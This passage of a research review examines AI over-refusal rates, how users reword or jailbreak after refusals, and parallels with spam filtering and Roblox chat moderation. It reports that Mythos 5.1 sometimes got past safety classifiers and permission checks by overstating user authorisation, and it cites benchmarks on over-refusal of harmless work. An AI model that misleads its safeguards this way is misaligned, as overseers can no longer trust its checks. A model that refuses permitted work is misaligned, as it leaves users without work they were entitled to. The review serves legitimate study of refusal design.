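| PHTest, harmless prompts | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

Developers are unlikely to see such high rates in ordinary work, because the harder benchmarks consist of prompts chosen because models tend to misjudge them. The comparison between the first two columns is more useful. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier caused about 74% of Opus 5's failures to answer harmless prompts.

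Progress in reducing over-refusal has also been uneven. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. But in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests for Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than the older Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused malicious ones more reliably.

None of these experiments tested whether a statement of authorisation changes a classifier's decision. The statement may have no effect, or it may make a flag more or less likely.

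### When models believe the user

Some models readily accept a claim of authorisation. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 simulated attacks by four models that were told the work was authorised penetration testing. When a model refused, it went ahead after at most one reminder that the work was authorised. The models might have complied without the claim of authorisation, but it clearly didn't stop them from helping.

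In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Claude Code refused to test a staging version of Wikipedia's login system for a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer, saying it couldn't verify the authorisation. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) considered the refusal appropriate because an attacker could make the same claim. They didn't compare it with Claude Code's response to the same request without the claim, so the example doesn't show that the claim caused the refusal.

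In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that three leading models refused a request to collect passwords from cloud storage and erase the activity logs, then complied when the same request had a different preamble. They argue that providers should judge requests by technical content and not rely on stated purposes. Under that policy, honestly stating a purpose wouldn't hurt a developer but would rarely help.

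Anthropic also treats too much trust as a problem. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and cites this in explaining why Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse in an audit of its behaviour. Training a model to be less trusting would make false claims less useful to attackers, but honest developers would also gain less from true ones. Programmes that check authorisation outside the prompt could avoid this trade-off.

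Context is more clearly useful in medicine. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on questions about mental health treatment. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in only 66% of answers to users who presented themselves as clinicians. They also gave these users fewer disclaimers about not being qualified to give medical advice.

Explaining the context doesn't reduce every kind of caution. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models wrote answers about 45% longer when users identified themselves as patients, physicians or researchers, but claims of expertise didn't reduce the number of caveats. In another medical test, *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. A doctor who explains the context may therefore get a more suitable answer, but there are few refusals to avoid.

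### What a developer would notice

These tests can measure how much rewording helps, but they don't involve developers who have to discover this for themselves. The authorisation effect would be hard to spot in everyday work. Suppose a developer sends 20 prompts with a statement of authorisation and 20 without, and the models refuse them at the competition study's rates of 21.8% and 13.7%. On average, the developer would see about four refusals in the first group and three in the second. There is about a one-in-three chance that the prompts without the statement would be refused at least as often as those with it.

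Few developers will make even that comparison. Someone who always explains the purpose never sees how the prompt would have done without the explanation. If the authorisation effect applied to Codex, for example, developers who followed the Codex guides' advice to describe work as defensive would get more refusals, and might not notice that the advice was the cause.

A developer who did notice would still have to choose whether to leave details out, reword them neutrally or accept a less useful answer. In the experiments, researchers made that choice in advance. In the competition study, they told a language model exactly what to remove, and no student decided to hide anything.

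AI agents may also do the rewording themselves. Campbell and colleagues worry that an autonomous agent can't rephrase a refused request as a person can. But Anthropic reports cases in which Mythos 5.1, during internal use, worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few related ones made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. An agent can therefore mislead a safeguard while trying to finish a user's task, even if the user never learns that rewording works.

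## What users do after a refusal, in chat logs and experiments

Rewording a refused prompt often works, but that doesn't show how often people try it. Public collections of chatbot conversations are better evidence, because they contain thousands of refusals and whatever the user typed next.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed 354,127 conversations from two such collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research site where visitors tried out different models in 2023. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that passed its visitors' messages to OpenAI's models. WildChat's operator was therefore the API customer, and its visitors were the end users.

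### Refusals decided by chance

Comparing all refused conversations with all answered ones would exaggerate the effect of a refusal. Most refused prompts are risky, and people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue even when they get an answer. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts.

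The adjustment relies on randomness, which can make a model refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. GPT-4 Turbo received the same request for a story based on the film *Encanto* in ten conversations, refusing nine times and complying once. Because the requests were identical, chance determined which one was answered. If users behave differently after the refusals, the refusal is probably the reason, much as in an experiment that assigned refusals at random.

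Exact duplicates are scarce, so Kireyev also compares prompts that are nearly alike. Two measures describe each conversation's first prompt: an embedding of its meaning and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. One version of the analysis pairs each refused prompt with a close match that the model answered. The main version uses every conversation and estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1].

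T = 1 means the model refused the first prompt. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. τ is the average effect of refusal on whether the user sends another message, among conversations where the model refused.

Nobody can observe what a refused user would have done if the request had been answered, so statistical models predict it from similar conversations. For one of the nine refused *Encanto* requests, the predicted chance of another message after an answer was 29%. The user left without sending one, so that conversation contributes 0 − 0.29 = −0.29 to the average. Answered conversations are then used to correct errors in the predictions.

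This analysis assumes that the embedding and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and what the user does next. That assumption could fail if the model refused because of signs of a jailbreak that the embedding missed. To overturn the result in six of the 13 groups that Kireyev could measure precisely, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

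### How often a refusal ended the conversation

Each of the 13 groups contains one model's conversations from one source. The table shows how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. "Risky" marks WildChat samples Kireyev filled with prompts that had raised some moderation signal.

| Model | Source | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
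| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
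| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven groups, a refusal reduced the chance that a user sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. These effects are large because many users stop after one answer anyway. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the published figures imply that about 14% of users continued after a refusal, compared with about 27% who would have continued after an answer.

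The other six groups show no distinguishable effect, for different reasons. Only about 1% to 2% of the GPT-4.1-mini group (by the same arithmetic) sent a second message even after an answer, so a refusal could not lower the figure much. The interval for the risky GPT-4o-mini group is wide enough to include both a large fall and a small rise.

Who the users are also matters. In the table, a refusal from the same version of GPT-4o drove away more than twice as many users in general traffic as in the risky sample. People who make sensitive requests may be more used to refusals, or more determined.

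### What the people who stayed did

Users sent another message after 3,046 of the about 22,000 refusals in the 13 groups, or roughly 14%. Kireyev had a language model sort these messages by type, along with 2,000 messages that followed answers. The table leaves out empty messages, which made up 13% of those sent after a refusal and 0.7% of those sent after an answer.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
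|---|---:|---:|
| Retried, rephrased or refined the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Used jailbreak-style tactics | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Moved to a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanked the model or made small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

In the first row, 58% of users returned to the same request after a refusal, but this was even more common after an answer, when people ask for changes or more detail. The figure therefore doesn't show that refusals made users reword their requests. It also combines clarifying rewrites, neutral rewording and plain repetition, and may include requests that users disguised.

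The second row is closer to evasive prompting. It covers jailbreak tactics such as asking the model to play a character who has no rules, which were three times as common after a refusal. But these are shares of the users who continued, and fewer users continue after a refusal. If the table's shares applied to the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo group, about 140 of 1,000 refused users would continue, and 27 of those would try a jailbreak. If the model had answered those 1,000 users instead, about 275 would have continued and 18 would have tried one, so refusing would increase the number who try a jailbreak by half.

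Even that increase may not be entirely due to the refusals. Kireyev matched prompts to estimate how many people left, but took the comparison messages from answered conversations in general. Some refused users had already opened with a jailbreak template, so their second attempt continued the same approach. A matched comparison would show how many people turned to such tactics because the model refused an ordinary request.

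Across all 13 groups, users followed about 2% of refusals with a message that used jailbreak-style tactics. The figure is low partly because it covers only the next message in the same conversation.

### The GPT-3.5 users who kept asking

Refusals seemed to make users noticeably more likely to continue only in the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, where the estimated rise was 8.2 points. Kireyev's main analysis accounts for the fact that many conversations came from the same internet addresses, since a few persistent people can produce a lot of them, and its interval is wide enough to include a fall. If every conversation were independent, the interval would be 6.0 to 10.3 points.

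Empty messages explain the apparent rise. They made up 41% of the messages this group sent after a refusal, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. Sending an empty message made the model respond again, which gave it another chance to comply, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 32% of refused users in this group continued, compared with an expected 24% after an answer. Excluding empty messages lowers the 32% to about 19%, so even in this group, a refusal probably made people less likely to type anything new.

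Sending an empty message after a refusal isn't evasive prompting, because the original request stays in the conversation and the provider can see that the user asked again. If the model then answers, it does so by chance. An API customer's software could do much the same by automatically resending any request that fails.

Some people in this group disguised their requests. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of the non-empty messages after a refusal and 4.6% of those after an answer. In most of the other non-empty messages, people retried or rephrased the request, so persistence was much more common than recognisable evasion.

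In this group, leaving a conversation does not always mean giving up. Kireyev matched 739 pairs of similar prompts here, 455 of them with almost identical wording. In one pair, someone at a single internet address sent the same jailbreak template in two conversations, left the one where the model refused, and continued the one where it complied. The analysis counts the refused conversation as a departure, although the person either tried again later or had already succeeded. When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different addresses, the estimate from this kind of matching fell from 7.0 points to 1.9, with an interval that included zero.

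### From chat users to developers

Kireyev's groups were not samples of false positives. The analysis kept prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, a threshold low enough to include both a medical exam question about facial nerves and a template telling the model to "do anything now". Nobody checked which of the refused requests the provider's rules allowed. The refusals came from the model itself, not from a separate classifier, and some may have been for tasks it couldn't do.

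The chat users also had less to lose than API customers. A visitor to a free chatbot has no business that depends on the account, and can close the page if the model refuses. A developer with a product to run can't leave as easily, which could make developers more persistent than chat users. But developers also have more reason to fear suspension, which could make them more cautious.

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly. In the survey, conducted in mid-2024, they asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task, then whether the person had tried to get the refused output anyway. About a quarter of the regular users said they had, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information.

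Grosse and Ebert call this jailbreaking, but their question would also cover someone who politely explained the request again. Their result counts people who had tried at least once, while Kireyev's figure of about 2% is a share of refusals, so both can be true. If each refusal had an independent 2% chance of leading to such an attempt, about a quarter of people would have made one after 14 refusals.

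*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up around 2.5% of sampled responses in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat. At those rates, most chat users would take a long time to get 14 refusals, but a security firm whose requests resemble attacks could get that many in a day.

In longer records, people persist for a while before they leave. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated from more than a year of use. When ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, some students rewrote the request and others quit. Students who often revised prompts or had to clarify them were more likely to stop using ChatGPT later. By contrast, apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of greater use.

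These refusals mostly concerned the system's abilities, so the students weren't trying to get past a safety filter. Still, their records suggest that the same student may reword a request first and leave later. Such a student would count as persistent in a study that stops at the first rewrite, but as gone in one that looks only at who remains months later.

### Softer refusals and explanations

If the form of a refusal affects how people respond, providers might reduce evasion without loosening their filters. Several experiments have tested different forms of refusal, but they measured people's opinions rather than what they typed next.

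In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people in the United States eight questions each to put to a chatbot. Each question came with an invented motive, either harmless or malicious. The researchers had prepared the responses in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, a vague partial answer, and a full answer.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial answers were the next best option, reducing negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's reactions depended most on how well the response matched their expectations, and hardly at all on the motive they were acting out.

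If false positives annoyed people much more than justified refusals do, participants assigned harmless motives should have reacted more strongly than they did. But they had no real task at stake and knew the motive was invented. A developer who loses an afternoon's work to a mistaken flag may feel resentment that role-play doesn't reproduce.

In Zheng and colleagues' version, the partial answer appears cooperative and never mentions a refusal, so people may be less irritated only because they don't realise that the model is holding back. If so, it has the same drawbacks as Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5, and the ratings don't capture them.

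Explanations seem to help only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people saw 18 questions with prepared answers. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals, and some groups also saw a short reason for each refusal. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 responses | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
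|---|---:|---:|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The gain in the second row was not statistically significant. People's overall opinion of the system was about the same in every group, however often it refused. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. This fits the idea that many people would accept a weaker model's reply instead of trying to get past a block.

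The stated reasons for the refusals were too little information or conflicting information, never safety. People might disguise a question if told it looks dangerous, but they have no reason to if told the facts are missing. The experiment couldn't detect this difference anyway, because participants couldn't rephrase a question. Zheng and colleagues' participants also saw only one prepared response to each question.

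Satisfaction is a poor substitute for that missing measurement. In Kireyev's data, short refusals from GPT-4 Turbo lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for long ones. In the GPT-3.5 group, short refusals were associated with an estimated 14.3-point increase, and long ones with almost no change. The GPT-3.5 estimates are too uncertain to establish that the two groups differ. But a curt refusal could plausibly make one person leave and another immediately try again, even if both would give it the same low rating.

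### Feeling misread

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 chatbot users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

Several users described refusals that amounted to false positives. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age when the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice. Another used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance and was thinking about a prayer when it said it couldn't break curses. That user found such replies insulting.

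The user who had talked about alcohol also began to wonder what the company would do with the information, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on the user's side. A mistaken refusal could lead to concealment in this way, since people who feel watched may disclose less, but this user didn't report hiding anything.

One professional described that reaction in human therapy. When a therapist has to report a suicidal client, the client may respond, "I'm not going to tell you anything." The therapist can then try to rebuild trust, but the professional doubted that an AI system could. The comparison is only suggestive, because calling the police breaches trust far more seriously than refusing a prompt.

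Users reported milder reactions. One came to see the refusals as justified. Another accepted that the refusals were intended for safety but still felt that nobody could help. The person who had asked about prayer switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. These examples show the range of responses, but there were too few interviews to tell how common each one is.

Some users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. A clarifying question would give an honest person a reason to add accurate details when they might otherwise leave or try different wording. It would also help an attacker, unless the system could check the answer. One user preferred obvious refusals to gentle redirection because they made it clear that something in the message had triggered the system. A user who knows this could use it equally well to clarify the message or to disguise it.

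### Requests known to be harmless

Research on refusals of clearly legitimate work tends not to cover what users do next. Campbell and colleagues, for example, didn't report what the students in the cyber defence competition did after a refusal.

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) covers a situation closer to a developer's. The study used language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, often because they classified the descriptions as too graphic, even though the prompts explained that the work was research. They almost always refused when the interviews contained offensive words, whatever the speaker meant by them.

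The researchers report that the analysis therefore left out much of what survivors had said. Softening the survivors' language might have produced more answers, but it would also have changed the evidence they were studying. People whose task depends on the exact text can't reword their prompts as freely as someone asking for code.

Programming conversations are closer to developers' work. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 of them from WildChat and found at least one refusal in 138. The models mostly declined because they lacked an ability, so a programmer who rewords a request after such a refusal is adapting to the tool's limits rather than to moderation. The refusal rate was highest (62.9%) when users wanted something other than text. The sample over-represents conversations in which the model didn't simply supply a program.

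None of these studies tracks what API customers request next after a confirmed false positive. A provider could do this by adapting Kireyev's method, using account records instead of internet addresses so that a retry in a new session would not be counted as the user leaving. The method would work better for refusals than for classifier blocks, because a classifier that reads only the prompt may give identical text the same score every time. Kireyev had a similar problem with a Llama 2 model, which refused 68% of its risky prompts so predictably that there were too few comparable answers.

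A provider that uses a classifier could compare harmless requests that scored just above the cutoff with those that scored just below it. The two sets should be similar, except that the filter flagged only the first. If customers whose requests were flagged later disguised more of their requests than the other customers did, the flags would be the likely cause.

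## How people adapted to spam filters, chat moderation and workplace security rules

Email has a longer record of how honest people respond when filters wrongly block them. By 2001, publishers were altering newsletters that subscribers had asked for, because spam filters kept blocking them. Some publishers wrote openly about it.

### How a content filter scores a message

SpamAssassin, a free filter that many companies and internet providers installed, adds up points for suspicious phrases. Word to the Wise's *Content, trigger words and subject lines* (2012) explains that a phrase might add half a point or more than three, and that most installations treat a total above five as spam. A newsletter with phrases worth 3, 1.5 and 1 points would score 5.5 and be treated as spam, but deleting any one of them would bring the total below five.

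Other filters learn their weights from examples. The naive Bayes filter, which was standard in the early 2000s, compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term on the right is the odds that a message is spam before the filter processes any words, and each word then raises or lowers those odds. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another.

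Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a message contains a word that is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds that the message is spam are then 20 to 1, or 95%. If it also contains a word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. A sender can therefore lower the odds by removing words common in spam or by adding words common in legitimate mail.

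### The spammer's best reply

Spammers broke up telltale words with punctuation and misspelled them, which defeated filters that looked for exact matches, as eWeek described in a review of 2003.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer, and is an early relative of the strategic classification models. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam that gets through and loses one unit for each word added or replaced. The spammer's best strategy is to find the fewest word changes that get the message past the filter, and to make them if there are fewer than 20.

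The filter can then account for those changes. When a message looks innocent, the filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this text and adds up their probabilities. If the total is high enough, it flags the message.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam.

| Spammer's tactic | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
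|---|---:|---:|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the improved filter undid almost all of the damage. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The improved filter produced at most one false positive, compared with two for the ordinary filter. Spammers in this model rarely send a message unaltered, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is probably legitimate.

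That last result depends on the assumption that honest senders never change their messages. If an honest publisher edits a flagged newsletter just enough to get it through, the new version may look like disguised spam, and the improved filter could block it.

In the model, each side also knows the other's costs and methods. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, and *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls it unrealistic for security. Even with that knowledge, the contest did not stabilize when the researchers let both sides keep adapting by adding words and retraining. The words that helped spam through stopped working in one round and worked again in the next.

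### Honest senders who changed their mail

Honest senders changed their mail to get past filters, sometimes using spammers' methods. Techdirt's *Bad Spelling To Avoid Filters* (2001) describes a legal newsletter that misspelled ordinary terms for sexual subjects because filters would otherwise have kept it from many readers. A trade publisher also put stray symbols into words that its articles on email had to discuss. In MarketingSherpa's *Is Your Broadcast Email Being Filtered Before People See It?* (2002), it said it had "no alternative" while filters looked for those words, and it told other publishers to do the same.

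These publishers disguised text to get past a filter, which is evasive. But they hid nothing from their readers, and MarketingSherpa explained its odd spellings in the same article.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities Say Legitimate Mailings Have Been Blocked by Spam Filters* (2003), a fundraiser at Amnesty International USA described a milder approach. The group avoided exclamation marks and text in capitals, and it had started sending its mailings in smaller batches so that their size wouldn't "sound the alarms". Avoiding exclamation marks and capitals is neutral rewording. Sending smaller batches is evasive splitting, though the sender was a well-known charity writing to people who had signed up.

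Others refused to adapt. When SpamAssassin flagged the February 2003 issue of Crypto-Gram, a security newsletter, its author Bruce Schneier suspected that the links and descriptions of scams in the text had triggered the filter. According to Slashdot's *Spam Catchers Block Latest Crypto-Gram*, he warned readers and said he didn't intend to alter the content.

Cohn and Newitz (2004), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recall being told that the group's newsletter wouldn't be delivered unless it stopped using words such as "spam" and "pornography". The EFF campaigns on internet policy, so it can hardly avoid the word "spam".

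Some people changed companies when spam filters seemed to be blocking their email. Techdirt's *The Downside To Spam Filtering* (2002) describes several emails to a web hosting company that went unanswered. When the writer phoned, the company guessed that its filter had blocked them because of the "dirt" in "Techdirt", and the writer soon took the business elsewhere. Prison Fellowship Ministries, a charity, found that up to 36,000 of the 60,000 people who received its daily commentary by email had missed at least one issue in about five months. AOL had blocked the company that sent the charity's mail, so rewording the emails would not have helped, and the charity eventually switched companies.

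False positives were common in these years, though nobody measured them well. The Christian Science Monitor's *You've got mail. But don't know it*, from January 2004, cites a finding by Return Path that filters misidentified 17% of the email advertisements users had requested. Return Path sold services to senders, so it benefited from concern about blocked mail. Rewording was apparently common too. In November 2002, MarketingSherpa (2002) wrote that most marketers already knew to avoid the obvious terms, but this was an impression, and it doesn't separate marketers who chose plainer words from those who disguised the original ones.

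Appeals were a poor alternative. Senders often learned of a block only when subscribers complained, and the rules were usually secret. Cohn and Newitz heard that some services took two weeks or longer to remove a sender from a blocklist, which is too slow for a campaign group with a vote in Congress the next day. The incentive models predict that senders will reword their messages under these conditions.

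But disguising words could backfire. In *Some Tips on Avoiding False Positives, For Senders*, SpamAssassin's developers invited honest senders to rephrase flagged sentences but warned them not to space out letters or add odd punctuation. Those tricks were far more common in spam, so a publisher who followed MarketingSherpa's advice could get a higher spam score.

### Judging the sender as well as the text

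SpamAssassin's developers also tried to recognise honest senders by giving bonus points to mail containing a short copyrighted text from a company called Habeas. Habeas licensed the text only for mail that wasn't spam and promised to sue anyone who broke the terms. Spammers could easily copy the text, but they risked being sued. No similar legal threat backs up a developer's claim in a prompt that a request is authorised.

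Under another scheme, senders posted a bond and lost money when recipients complained. Cohn and Newitz objected that small groups might not be able to pay, and that political opponents could cost a group money by filing false complaints. In *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, Buchheit (2007) argued that a good reputation system could deliver honest bulk mail without charging for it.

Such a system has to identify who sent each message, and two methods for doing this became standard. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, list the servers allowed to send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) attaches a digital signature that the receiving server can check. Neither method checks whether the recipient wants the mail. Spammers adopted both too, and eWeek pointed out that this made the spammers easier to track.

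*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes using both SPF and DomainKeys, DKIM's predecessor, to classify domains by their record. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) explains how this worked at Gmail. Google counted how much spam and legitimate mail came from each source, using its automatic classifier and users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks. It turned the counts into a score, and mail from sources with very low scores went straight to the spam folder.

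Under the naive Bayes formula, a good record can make rewording pointless, because reputation in effect replaces the general odds of spam with the odds for one sender. If half of an unknown sender's mail is likely to be spam, a message with the word that is 20 times as common in spam has a 95% chance of being spam. The chance is only 2% for a sender with one spam message in every 1,000, so that sender gains almost nothing by removing the word.

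Spammers also began to exploit sender reputation. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers created thousands of accounts on reputable free email services, whose mail passed authentication, and got people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Companies now openly sell reputation-building. Mailwarm's *Words That Trigger Spam Filters* promotes a service whose own accounts open a customer's emails, reply to them and move them out of the spam folder.

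### The Gmail and Yahoo rules

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced new requirements for bulk email senders. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) set out Google's rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, these senders had to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep spam complaints below a fixed limit. Yahoo's rules are similar but, according to GMass, don't specify how many messages count as bulk.

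In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google asks senders to keep their complaint rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender whose 5,000 messages all reach the inbox, 0.3% is 15 complaints. If the rate goes above 0.3%, Google won't help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

Splitting a mailing across addresses doesn't avoid the rules as easily as it might once have. Google adds up all the mail from one primary domain, so 2,500 messages from a company's main address and 2,500 from its promotions address count as 5,000. A sender who reaches the threshold even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

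Google also tells senders why it has rejected a message, with separate error codes for failures of SPF, DKIM and other requirements. An honest sender can fix the named fault without changing the message's text. The o1 customers who were told only to "try again with a different prompt" did not have that option.

The content rules in Google's *Email sender guidelines* are mostly about honesty, such as rules against hidden text and subject lines made to look like replies. The guidelines contain no list of banned words. Google acknowledges that some legitimate messages may be marked as spam, and relies on recipients to correct the error.

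Senders responded to Google's authentication requirements. Kumaran reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. For the 2024 rules, Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figure of a further 65% reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. However, 37% of senders in a survey by the email company Mailgun were unfamiliar with the rules, although many of those sent too little mail to be affected.

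Enforcement was gradual. The deadline slipped after email companies explained how hard it would be to meet, according to a review linked from Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*. Google stepped up its rejections only in November 2025.

### Did identity make rewording unnecessary?

People who advise bulk senders mostly play down the importance of avoiding particular words to get past spam filters. ClickZ's *Dirty Words Don't Tell the Whole Story* told marketers that authentication and reputation mattered more than taking "free" out of a subject line. Word to the Wise's *Content Filters* went further in 2016, saying that single words in a subject line no longer hurt delivery. As evidence, it cited a message from the games company Blizzard that had "FREE" in capitals and several exclamation marks. Spam Resource (2024) called warnings about trigger words "silly" and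 said that recipients' interest in a sender's mail mattered far more than its content.

The Blizzard message is a useful example but weaker evidence than Word to the Wise suggests, because Blizzard was a large company writing to its own players. Its success is consistent with the idea that a sender's good record outweighs suspicious wording, but it doesn't show whether the same subject line would have worked for an unknown sender.

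Better content filters could also explain the change. Over the same years, Google and others replaced short word lists with systems trained on huge numbers of messages. These systems should be less likely to misjudge a message because of a single word, whoever sent it. In 2012, Word to the Wise expected content filtering to become more important because spammers had found many ways around filters based on the sending address.

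Early email authentication doesn't seem to have fixed delivery problems quickly. ClickZ's *The Tide Is Turning for Authentication* reports that 20.5% of the mail Return Path tracked in the second half of 2005 was blocked or sent to a bulk folder, compared with a high of 22% the year before. Some of that mail may have been filtered correctly.

The figures on the 2024 rules don't settle the matter either, because they are counts of unauthenticated messages, not of changes in wording. None of these sources measured how many honest senders changed their wording before and after they had a good record. Researchers could test this directly by sending the same text from established and new domains and recording which domain owners started editing it.

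A sender's identity seems to have helped least when the subject resembles abuse. Spam Resource, a newsletter about spam, still has messages filtered when they mention domains with a bad reputation. A reader in France said a filter kept catching the newsletter because of the word "spam", even after the reader had corrected it five times. Schneier's description of scams had also triggered filters two decades earlier. An ordinary shop with a good record, though, probably has little reason left to disguise a word.

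Habits have outlasted the old filters. Mailwarm still published a list of trigger words for 2025, and recommended regular language checks alongside authentication.

### Players who had messages masked on Roblox

Roblox, an online gaming platform with many young users, replaces suspect words in its chat with hash signs. The player sees at once that something was blocked and can try again. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and their co-authors recorded video of the public chat in four popular games for 336 hours during 2024 and 2025. They used text-recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or about 4%.

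To study evasion, the researchers sampled users with at least seven masked messages, choosing them from different games and levels of masking. They read 12,612 messages involving 94 users and stopped when new cases revealed no new techniques.

Many of these players changed their wording after a message was blocked. Most often they spread the meaning over several short messages. Others respelled words, replaced letters with symbols, used code words or rephrased the sentence. Some tried one variant after another to see what would get through the filter. One of them wanted to name another chat service and complained about the masking while trying.

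The researchers couldn't confirm whether the flags were right because they saw messages only after Roblox had masked the flagged words. Many users were clearly breaking the rules with insults, sexual remarks or requests for a child's contact details. A few cases look more innocent to an adult, such as a player who rearranged a sentence to give a first name, but a platform for children has reasons to block personal information.

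The 94 users also can't be used to estimate how common evasion is. They make up less than 0.1% of the players recorded, and the researchers chose people with many masked messages because they expected such people to evade. The study gives no count of how many of the 94 did so, and it has no comparison group of players who gave up after one harmless message was masked. The software also sometimes misread hash signs as the digit 4, so a few apparent code words containing a 4 could be ordinary words that were partly masked.

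Roblox's filter missed meaning that players had spread across messages, although the company could still reconstruct it from its own records. Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox assess whole conversations and reserve slower, more careful checks for users with many earlier flags. They didn't test whether either measure reduces evasion.

They tried to read conversations for meaning themselves, using a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, to find unsafe ones in blocks of 50 messages. On 2,000 blocks that people had labelled, it found 71% of the unsafe ones, but even with the extra context, only 31% of its flags were correct. Children's slang and transcription errors made the task harder than reading a typical API request.

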